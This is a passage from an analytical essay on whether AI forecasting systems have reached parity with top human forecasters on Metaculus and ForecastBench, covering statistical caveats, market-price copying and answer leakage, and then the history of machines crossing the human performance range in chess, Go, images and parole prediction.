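Bots probably improved over the first four seasons, even though their scores suggest that they stagnated or got worse. One of Metaculus's plain bots used GPT-4o throughout and changed only slightly. It ranked 4th of 55 bots, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. If its accuracy stayed about the same, other bots must have been overtaking it, though ranks are a rough measure because the field kept changing. The Pros could have pulled further ahead even as the bots improved. The first two seasons had only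 yes-or-no questions, and harder types were added in 2025. The Pros had also been practising together, and some told Metaculus that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped them.

These forecasters had long records of accuracy, and they said they were still learning. This counts against any argument that depends on the top of the human range being fixed.

In spring 2026, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions but led by only 1.25 points, because the bots' wins were often larger. This could mean that the Pros were better forecasters and the bots got lucky a few times, or that the Pros were a little overconfident. An overconfident forecaster can score higher on most questions and still do worse on average. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 97%. The second forecaster will score about 7 points higher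 nine times out of ten and 120 points lower the other time, which averages out to about 5 points per question below the first.

Ninety-nine questions are too few to tell whether a gap this small is real. Given how much scores varied from question to question in spring, a lead of 1.25 points would need around 800 questions to be statistically significant. Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie, since the data don't establish that the true difference is zero. The data do rule out a lead close to the 20 points of a year earlier.

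### Teams and individuals

The individual results look better for the humans. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros beat every bot. In spring 2026, nine of the ten beat every bot, even though the teams were nearly level. In summer, four of the ten did, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

Pooling is one reason the teams were closer than the individuals. Against the Pro team, the best bot of spring 2026 scored −4.51 alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Pooling probably helped the Pros less, because they had seen one another's forecasts and could adjust their own before Metaculus took the median. An individual Pro's score therefore includes some of the benefit of teamwork, unlike a bot's.

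The individual ranking also sums points over all questions, so a bot is penalized for each one it misses. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points on the 71 questions it answered in spring, a higher average than six of the ten Pros had, but it ranked 15th. Some of that average may be luck, since it answered fewer questions. Still, a bot can rank low because it crashes on a quarter of the questions rather than because it forecasts badly.

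Luck also puts the Pros at a disadvantage when each is compared with every bot. To beat them all, a Pro had to outscore 274 bots in summer, up from 173 in spring, and the top score in a larger group is likely to be higher through luck alone. This may explain part of the fall in the number of Pros who beat every bot, from nine to four. The team comparison avoids the problem by choosing the bots on separate questions.

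The average bot is far behind the Pros. When Wilson combined all 274 summer bots into one team, it scored −12.08. The systems that have caught up with the Pros are a small group that Metaculus picked for their record, much as it had picked the Pros.

### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems also took the top two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). This was the first time an AI had won the seasonal contest, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Metaculus (2026) describes the Cup as its most popular tournament for humans. Anyone can enter, including bots, but bots can't win prizes.

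Bots had been rising in the Cup's rankings for a year. ManticAI, a bot from a British start-up, came eighth in summer 2025, as Booth reported in *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (2025). A bot from the company Preseen came third the following spring.

Winning the Cup is nevertheless weaker evidence than tying with the Pros. The summer 2025 contest had only 60 questions, and Metaculus warns that with samples this small, the bots' results against top forecasters in recent Cups could be noise. The Cup also has hundreds of entrants, so the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. As more bots enter, the chance that one is lucky enough to win rises, even if none has become more accurate.

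Entrants also choose which questions to answer, and many answer only a few. One of Metaculus's plain bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, in the top 7%. But only 51 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 37th among those, well below the middle. Its high overall rank came largely from answering more questions than most entrants did. Metaculus also reveals the crowd's forecast after a while on the public site, so a bot there can learn from the people it is competing against, which it can't do in the Pro comparison.

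The leaderboard could also change a lot in a short time. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two humans with 621 and 588. By the final ranking, a second AI had passed both humans. In spring, laertes was on the bot team but didn't make the top 20 when Metaculus ranked bots and Pros individually on the shared questions. It may have improved since then, or it may have been lucky in the summer.

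In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville compares Cup results to exhibition matches. He writes a newsletter on forecasting and has been working with Preseen, so he has a professional interest in AI forecasting doing well. But he was skeptical until recently, and his reasons for changing his mind don't depend much on who won the Cup.

### Research in place of judgment

In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thought the models might be unsuited to forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights near the limits of human knowledge. He dropped that objection after models began to solve important open problems in mathematics. By August 2026, the tournament results and a finding of probable parity on the ForecastBench benchmark had convinced him that AI was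 close to top human performance.

He still thinks that a model's judgment is generally worse than a person's, because it lacks the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. But he now thinks judgment matters less than he used to believe, since people often rely on it only because the proper analysis would take too long. A machine can do that analysis. It can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates, and in half an hour it can do research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

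If de Neufville is right, a bot could match the Pros mainly by reading more. That advantage would differ from the one in the argument about low-feedback tasks, where the machine learns from recorded outcomes, as the New York bail model did. Most tournament bots run on general-purpose models, though some developers train models on resolved questions or correct their forecasts with Platt scaling. Extra information also helped the machine more than people in Lin and colleagues' recidivism experiment, where a fuller description of each defendant improved the statistical model's rankings but hardly improved people's.

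Some tournament evidence supports him. When developers removed the AIA Forecaster's search tools in a live test, its Brier score became 3.6 times worse. Prize winners in fall 2025 made about 28 model calls per question, compared with about 7 for other entrants. In the spring 2026 survey, bots whose makers focused on research tended to do slightly better than those whose makers focused on reasoning, but the link was weak and could be due to chance.

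But research can't be the whole explanation. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of its plain bots. Both bots in a pair used the same model, one at the standard setting and one set to reason for longer. The longer-reasoning bot won in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference, that would happen once in 256 times, though the evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests because all the bots answered the same questions. With GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. Getting more out of the same prompt by reasoning for longer is closer to judgment than to research. Earlier models had shown no consistent benefit from longer reasoning, and in the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI's o3 did worse with it.

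De Neufville also lists things the bots still do badly. They can't read some web pages that people can, especially ones that depend on JavaScript, and he expects their forecasts to improve when that changes. Like human forecasters, they also sometimes misapply probability, give too much weight to their own reasoning, or miss connections that another forecaster would make.

### Professionals who use AI

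Metaculus confirms that the Pros also use AI, and de Neufville says top forecasters already use it to find information and add to their own analysis. So the tournaments compare bots working alone with people who can consult language models.

How much the Pros gain from this is unclear. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved the participants' forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. Pros are already better forecasters and may gain less. The Pros Metaculus asked in 2025 said AI tools had helped them less than teamwork had. But the models have improved a great deal since, and a Pro in 2026 may rely on them more.

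If AI makes the Pros better, a bot team that ties with them is probably better than the same Pros would be without AI. But AI could also make some Pros worse. A Pro who accepts a model's base rate to save research time may lose some of the advantage that Pros had over bots in 2025, and the gap would then narrow partly because the Pros' forecasts got worse. Metaculus could test this by giving the same questions to a second team of Pros who agree not to use language models.

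## What parity with superforecasters means on ForecastBench

Metaculus gives its bots and Pros the same questions in the same week. ForecastBench, the other main comparison between AI and top human forecasters, matches current systems against superforecasters who took part only once, in July 2024. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The claim that machines have caught up with them comes from *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute. The newest systems have answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered, so the claim rests on a statistical comparison of scores on different questions.

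### The questions and the human round

Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from public data series. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27 than in an average 30 days of the previous year. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of that month. A forecaster's overall score is the average of its scores on the two types.

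Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters for the human comparison in *ForecastBench*. Each person received 20 questions at random from a set of 200. Members of the public had an hour to answer, while the superforecasters had nine days and, from about halfway through, could see and discuss one another's forecasts. For each question, the researchers scored the median forecast of about 49 members of the public and the median forecast of about eight superforecasters.

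These were the first Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The public beat every model, but only by 0.001, and its lead came entirely from the market questions. On dataset questions, the best model was already more accurate than the public. The superforecasters were well ahead of both the public and the models on both types of question.

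### Comparing scores on different questions

A forecaster who gets easy questions will have a better Brier score than an equally good one who gets hard questions. The institute therefore adjusts each score for question difficulty.

On a market question, the adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the price was 90%, a forecaster said 80%, and the event happened. The forecaster's error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.01, so the adjusted score is +0.03. On a harder question, the price was 40%, another forecaster said 50%, and the event happened. That forecaster's error is 0.25 and the market's is 0.36, so the adjusted score is −0.11. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster does better after the adjustment despite having the larger raw error.

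Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of all the forecasters who answered them. It treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster's skill and one for the question's difficulty, and finds the numbers that best fit the scores from all rounds. Models that took part in several rounds make it possible to compare forecasters who answered different questions. If the superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 in 2024, and model B beat model A by 0.02 on other questions in 2025, the superforecasters' estimated lead over model B is 0.01.

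That estimate assumes that model A was as good in 2025 as in 2024, but it may have become worse as its knowledge of the world went out of date. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data and code, reports that the institute leaves models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. It also describes the institute's own simulations, in which the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. So adjusting the scores is much better than leaving them unadjusted, though each extra link in the chain adds some error.

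### The record from 2024 to 2026

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that by October 2025 the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. The institute hadn't surveyed the public again, so the drop reflects only the arrival of better models. The drop in rank also overstates the change, because the leaderboard can list one model several times with different prompts.

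The best model was then GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the superforecasters had eliminated 68% of that error and GPT-4.5 had eliminated 60%. The best models' scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

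| | Superforecasters | Best model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (not adjusted for difficulty) | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 |

The gaps are easier to compare than the scores. The superforecasters made no new forecasts, but their score moved from 0.096 to 0.081 and then to 0.086 because the institute introduced the difficulty adjustment and the pool of questions kept changing.

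The same thing happened after March 2026, when the institute began ranking forecasters on a new scale, the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) explains that the index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Between April and August the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6. Dominus traced the whole fall to the pool of questions, which had become harder on average. A reader comparing the two leaderboards might have thought the superforecasters were getting worse.

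In March, Kučinskas and colleagues projected parity for March 2027 on the old scale and May 2027 on the new one. Superforecasters were more cautious in a survey the institute published in February. Their median prediction was that AI would beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, and the experts' median was 2030.

The institute announced likely parity on July 16, 2026. The top system came from the company Cassi AI, and the test of whether it differed from the superforecasters gave *p* = 0.41. The same test gave 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system now also ranked above them on market questions, which no identified system had done before.

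### No significant difference

As with the Metaculus results, a high *p*-value doesn't show that the two sides are equal. Cassi's *p*-value of 0.41 means the data are consistent with equality, but they may also be consistent with a sizeable gap, and we can't tell from the *p*-value alone.

Suppose a system scores 0.002 worse than the superforecasters, with a standard error of 0.010 on the difference. The *p*-value is about 0.42, close to Cassi's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.018 lead for the system to a 0.022 lead for the superforecasters. That range includes GPT-4.5's deficit in October 2025. With the same standard error, any system that measured less than about 0.016 behind would count as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters at the usual 5% level. By the institute's earlier estimate, systems take a year to improve by 0.016.

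The assumed standard error of 0.010 is realistic. In 2024, the 95% interval around the superforecasters' score ran from 0.076 to 0.116, which implies a standard error of about that size.

To show that two forecasters are equally good, a researcher has to choose a margin, the largest difference that still counts as equal, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. With a margin of 0.005, the interval in the example would have to be about a quarter as wide, which takes about 15 times as many questions. New rounds add questions for the machines but not for the superforecasters. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and these determine half of their overall score.

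The institute is cautious too. Because many of the scores have overlapping margins of error, it thinks the machines have more likely drawn level than moved ahead. "Likely parity" seems fair as a best estimate, but it isn't a finding that the gap is negligible.

The number of entries is another reason for doubt. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who expected that, with enough evaluations, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Its publisher, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the point is correct. The leaderboard had 273 entries in August, so it has the same problem with lucky winners as the Metaculus Cup.

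An early result faded in this way. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and ranks new entries within about ten days. By mid-April, three of the four had dropped below them, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July, however, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard. Luck is a less likely explanation for 17 such entries than for one or two, even though several came from the same team and would tend to be lucky together.

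### A baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the parity announcement, objects that the institute is comparing improving machines with human forecasts collected at one point in time. It adds that those forecasts never represented superforecasting well. About eight people forecast each question, working largely alone and hardly updating their forecasts. Good Judgment assigns at least 16 people to even a small project and lets them revise their forecasts as news comes in.

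Good Judgment's April statement that the participants "did not work in teams" is overstated, because for roughly half of the nine days they could read one another's reasoning and discuss each question. The complaint about group size and updating is sound, since a larger group that kept revising its forecasts would probably have scored better.

The age of the baseline could distort the comparison in either direction. Superforecasters may have improved since 2024, partly because they can now use AI. But on market questions, the comparison between 2024 and 2026 relies on market prices, which may also have become more accurate, perhaps because bots now trade on the markets. If they have, recent systems face a stricter standard than the superforecasters did, and the adjusted scores understate how good the systems are. The institute acknowledges only that its extrapolation "grows less reliable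 over time", which is probably all anyone can say without new human forecasts.

Good Judgment also pointed to Metaculus, where it said the Pros had beaten the bots by a large margin every quarter. Wilson has since reported a statistical tie for summer 2026. The Metaculus tournament has few of the faults that Good Judgment finds in ForecastBench, and its result is similar, which is good reason to think that the old baseline alone doesn't explain the parity on ForecastBench.

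The institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. On November 19, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander was still citing the July post as the evidence that AI had caught up. Good Judgment expects that a second one-off round would only "reset the clock" on the problem. It wants a continuing contest in which people and machines keep updating their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have asked.

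### Questions that suit machines

Answering a dataset question mostly requires looking up a series, working out how often it has risen or fallen by the required amount, and adjusting for recent news. A program can do that for hundreds of series at once, while a person with 20 questions may not bother to download the data. Good Judgment adds that the templates and sources are now public. The superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024, whereas developers have since had two years to build systems for these questions.

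The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, so it emphasized Cassi's rank on market questions, which often call for judgment about events with no close precedent. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are "dataset questions in market clothing" and cites two examples from the institute's footnotes: whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

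Another limit of the market questions is that the market had nearly settled many of them before anyone made a forecast. Dominus found that the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100% in about half of them. A forecaster can gain very little on these questions. If the price is 97% and the event happens, even a perfect forecast improves on the market's score by only 0.0009. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the other half, where the superforecasters have fewer than 57 resolved questions.

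These criticisms narrow the claim of parity but do not refute it. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, though the institute planned to add questions about quantities in fall 2026. The benchmark also does not test whether a forecaster can choose useful questions, which Good Judgment says language models still do badly.

Questions about how events depend on each other seem to be harder for machines. In 2024 the researchers asked models about pairs of events, such as the chance that both a recession and a stock-market record would occur. Counting these pairs in the overall scores widened the superforecasters' lead over the best model from 0.026 to 0.054 (0.076 against 0.130). The superforecasters hadn't forecast the pairs, so the researchers multiplied their forecasts for the individual events, which treats the events as independent. Alexander reports that around late 2025 the institute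 tested conditional forecasts, such as "if the Democrats win, how likely is a crash?", and found models significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts he talked to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts.

### One system against a median

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post, as copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the comparison was unfair to the models. It set a single model against the pooled judgment of several superforecasters, and pooling usually improves forecasts. The commenter suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a group of models with a group of superforecasters.

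The objection was valid for GPT-4.5, which answered each question alone. It applies less to the systems of 2026, because most of them pool forecasts too. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, published in January by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes the leading entries. xAI had its model search the web, make eight forecasts and average them. Eight is also the average number of superforecasters per question. Cassi's system collected forecasts from two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, and another model then read their reasoning and gave a final answer. Eight runs of one model probably share more mistakes than eight people do, so the machines may gain less from pooling.

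Good Judgment thinks the comparison is unfair in the opposite way, because eight superforecasters are too few. Both objections can be right, since they concern different claims. A system that ties with the median of eight is probably more accurate than a typical superforecaster working alone. ForecastBench can't show whether it would also tie with a full team of 16.

### Copying the market price

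Systems on the main leaderboard can see a market price for each market question, so a system can score well by repeating it. GPT-4.5 nearly did this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues, who reported this, said copying prices reveals little about a model's own ability. They also kept a separate leaderboard for models without access to prices or tools.

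Good Judgment complains that the July post doesn't mention copying from the market, and that nobody has explored whether the top systems do it. Cassi's system does use the market price. If its finished forecast differs a lot from that price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the system's score by nearly 0.01, when the system was 0.017 behind the superforecasters.

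The superforecasters could see market prices as well, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using the price is sensible for a person or a machine because it is good evidence, but improving on it is a harder test.

Dominus ran that test on 527 entries. The adjusted score on a market question subtracts the market's error, so a forecaster who always submitted the due-date price would score zero, and anyone who scores below zero has beaten the market. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system, at −0.0220, and the superforecasters, at −0.0173.

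This standard is slightly unfair to a forecaster that copies the market price, because the price forecasters saw was ten days older than the due-date price and a little less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077. Even so, three-quarters of the leaderboard's entries did no better than the older price would have. The institute's own models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. They scored 68.1 when given the price, less than the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating it unchanged.

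Dominus also reports results without the correction for just Cassi and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.004 and 0.017), on the grounds that other people had singled out these two before the analysis, so they didn't come from a search through 527 entries. This reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute named Cassi's system after seeing it at the top of the market rankings, which were based partly on the same questions. Dominus also counts 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had any real advantage, about two would be expected to pass the usual threshold by luck, which is the number that did.

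Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047 on market questions, but their confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference. This lead is much less certain than either one's lead over the market price.

A forecast can also be worth having without beating the price. Someone who is too confident may score badly and still notice things that traders have missed. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, tested for this by combining the price *m* with a forecast *p* to get a new probability *q*:

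ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = *a* + *b* ln[*m*/(1 − *m*)] + *c* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

The researchers chose *a*, *b* and *c* to fit the outcomes as well as possible, then repeated the fit without the last term. If the forecast contains no information that the price lacks, the two versions do about equally well. They measured the improvement from the last term as the average increase in the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, in nats. Raising that probability from 60% to 66% adds about 0.095 nats. An extra term always improves the fit slightly by chance, by about 1/(2*N*) nats with *N* questions, so the researchers subtracted that amount.

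Over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the models the institute runs itself added about 0.001 nats, equivalent to raising a probability of 60% to 60.06%. Newer models added no more than older ones. The superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in their one round. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models added −0.003.

Part of that difference may come from fresher news. The analysis appears to use the market price from the day the institute set the questions. On those 56 questions, the price scored 0.131 and the superforecasters' median 0.087, a lead of 0.044. Dominus used the price from the due date on nearly the same questions and found 0.100 against 0.083, a lead of 0.017. More than half of the superforecasters' apparent advantage over the price seems to disappear when the price reflects the same days of news. Many of the institute's models had no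 access to news, so their forecasts could not take those days into account.

The near-zero result also does not apply to the systems behind the parity claim, which search for information and combine several models. As a group, the outside entries added about 0.004 nats, but that average falls to almost zero without their best round. Vaticinus Research, which builds forecasting systems itself, hypothesizes that forecasters add information through research and not through larger models.

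If Cassi's lead over the market is real, its system must be doing more than copying the market price, because copying could at best match the market's accuracy. But the evidence that plain language models add almost no information to the price is much stronger than the evidence that Cassi's system adds some.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market in forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to its written reasoning for one meeting, the system "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters did better than the market in September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. But the Fed normally meets only eight times a year, and forecasting 100% instead of 92% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.0064.

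Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) adds newer evidence that superforecasters can beat a market. It compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming the Democrat would win in Alaska, where the count wasn't finished. The superforecasters' lead would be wider if the Republican won. The 16 races are far from independent tests, because a national swing moves many of them together. In Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters were more confident in the Democrat than the market was, and all three Democrats won. The comparison included no AI system.

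### Tests on past questions

Like the Metaculus tournaments, ForecastBench uses only questions that are still unresolved when the forecasts are due. Many other claims about AI forecasting come from tests on past questions, where the answers can leak to the model.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that leaks are hard to prevent. The choice of questions alone can give away answers. One test set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could resolve before 2036 only if the answer was yes, so a model could get it right from the selection rule alone, without any information about Sudan. In another set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason.

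Search engines leak answers more subtly. A researcher can restrict a search to pages from before a certain date, but the ranking of those pages may still reflect what happened later. One such search returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened on January 6, 2021. A model that reads the article gets a hint that the certification of the vote will soon matter.

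A small leak of information about outcomes can be enough to produce parity with superforecasters. In 2025 the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median (lower is better). Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results they checked. If leaks replaced a 50% forecast with a certain and correct one on one question in 50, they would improve the average score by 0.005, more than the 0.003 lead.

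Developers still need past questions, because live ones take weeks or months to show whether a change helped. FutureSearch (2026) developed its bot mostly on resolved questions. The bot was first of 163 in Metaculus's summer tournament when FutureSearch wrote about it. FutureSearch says the bot is also ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench, and it treats only the live rankings as authoritative.

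## How long machines took to pass the human range

Machines' likely parity with the superforecasters in July 2026 marks the end of their passage through the human range in forecasting. The second premise of the argument about low-feedback tasks is that machines cross the whole range in one step. To time a crossing, a researcher chooses a measure, sets a bottom and a top for the human range on it, and counts the years between a machine first reaching the bottom and one first reaching the top. If the premise is right, the crossing time should be close to zero in bail, recidivism and forecasting, however long it was in tasks where people learn a lot from practice.

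### Chess, Go and photographs

AI Impacts has timed several crossings, all outside the three tasks.

| Task | Machine reaches the bottom | Machine reaches the top | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 (beginner) | 2006 (highest human rating) | about 49 years |
| Go | by 1987 (beginner) | 2017 (best player in the world) | over 30 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | 3 years |

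*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) defines the human range as running from an Elo rating of 800, typical of a beginner, to 2882, the highest rating any human had reached. The Bernstein program of 1957, apparently the first complete chess program, probably played at about 800, though that figure comes from a diagram whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. Rybka passed the highest human rating in 2006 with a rating of 2902. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Programs gained an average of about 43 points a year inside the human range and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, so their progress didn't slow after they passed the best human rating.

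The dates for Go are rougher because early programs didn't play in tournaments and so had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that they were better than beginners by 1987. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. That October, a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new version should win more than half of its games against him, because multiplying odds of 11 to 89 by odds of 89 to 11 gives even odds.

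In the ImageNet task, a person or program sees a photograph and has five guesses at its category. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the bottom of the human range on five untrained people, whose error rates ran from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The top is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred images. A program beat the untrained median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another beat the better annotator in 2015 with 4.5%. Both ends of the range are uncertain. The best program of 2010 was already close to the worst of the five untrained people, and the annotator judged only 1,500 images, so the 0.6-point difference in 2015 could be luck.

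Hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories, and AI Impacts doesn't know how well a talented person could do after years of training, whereas many talented people have trained for years at chess. A commenter on Grace's 2015 post suggested that people may pick competitive games because practice improves play so much, which would give games unusually wide human ranges. This fits the argument's first premise, that where few people have practised, the range is narrow and a machine can cross it quickly. But image programs were also improving very fast at the time, from 28.2% errors to 4.5% in five years, so a narrow range doesn't fully explain the quick crossing.

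Machines can also take a long time to match a profession's judgments. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, by Johnson, covers an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the back of the eye. On average, 14 ophthalmologists caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. An algorithm caught 88% and cleared 84% in 1996. In late 2016, Google's algorithm caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, on a par with eight ophthalmologists. Johnson estimates that the crossing took about ten years, but the two results are twenty years apart. Those twenty years cover only the progress from just below the experts to slightly above them.

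### The parole tally of 1928

The oldest comparison Grove and Meehl know of between experts and a formula is about parole. In 1928, the Illinois State Board of Parole published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of offenders paroled from three state prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age, type of crime and length of sentence, and counted how many were favorable, which a clerk could do with a pencil.

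Prison psychiatrists had also made predictions, and the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two sets in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. These figures are from the passage Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

| | Tally | One psychiatrist | Another psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when predicting success | 76% | 85% | 80% |
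| Right when predicting failure | 69% | 30% | 51% |

The tally was slightly worse than the psychiatrists at predicting success and much better at predicting failure. It also made a prediction for every case, while the psychiatrists could call a case doubtful. Meehl couldn't tell how many cases they had left out, but if these were the hard ones, the psychiatrists would have been less accurate across all cases than their figures suggest.

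Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, correct the number of Burgess's parolees from the 1,000 in Meehl's book to 3,000, and count three psychiatrists. They also write that expert opinion had determined which facts were favorable, so the tally was unlikely to overfit the data. However, Burgess gave a point for each category whose members had violated parole less often than average, so he used the outcomes he was predicting to build the tally. This probably improved its accuracy very little, because he had 3,000 cases and gave only one point per fact.

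The study can't show how long machines took to cross the human range, because it included no untrained people and nobody had tested an earlier formula. The first time anyone compared them, a mechanical method did about as well as the experts. This result is consistent with either a crossing in one step or a slow one that nobody had measured.

### Why a crude formula can beat an expert

Burgess's result was typical. By 1954 Meehl had found 16 to 20 studies comparing formulas with experts, nearly all of them about success in training, recidivism or recovery from psychosis. The formula did about as well as the experts or better in all but one. Grove and Meehl later counted 136 studies, of which 64 favored the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favored the expert. They counted a study as favoring one side only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. Grove,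 Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10% in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*.

In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more. Their experience and training made little or no difference to how well they did compared with the formula. This is good evidence for the first premise, and it comes from many professions beyond the courts.

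A formula also beat most of the experts in a study of college grades in Meehl's book. Fourteen counselors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students after interviewing each for 45 minutes to an hour. The formula used only an aptitude test and the student's rank in high school, both of which the counselors knew. Eleven counselors did worse than the formula, and the other three did better, but not significantly. When the weaker counselors could use the formula's predictions, they did as well as the good ones. But counselors who saw the formula's prediction first tended to be less accurate than the formula, as most judges in the mid-Atlantic city were when they overrode their risk tool.

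The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought that experts are good at choosing which facts matter and bad at combining them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the example of two applicants to graduate school. One has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Among serious applicants, test scores run from about 500 to 800 and grades from 3.0 to 4.0, and most judges have little idea how to weigh one against the other.

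A crude rule measures how far up each scale an applicant stands and adds the two results. The first applicant gets 0.83 + 0.30 = 1.13 and the second gets 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30, so the second ranks higher. Equal weights may well be wrong, but the rule applies them to everyone. A committee member might give more weight to grades in one file and to test scores in the next, and those shifts add error.

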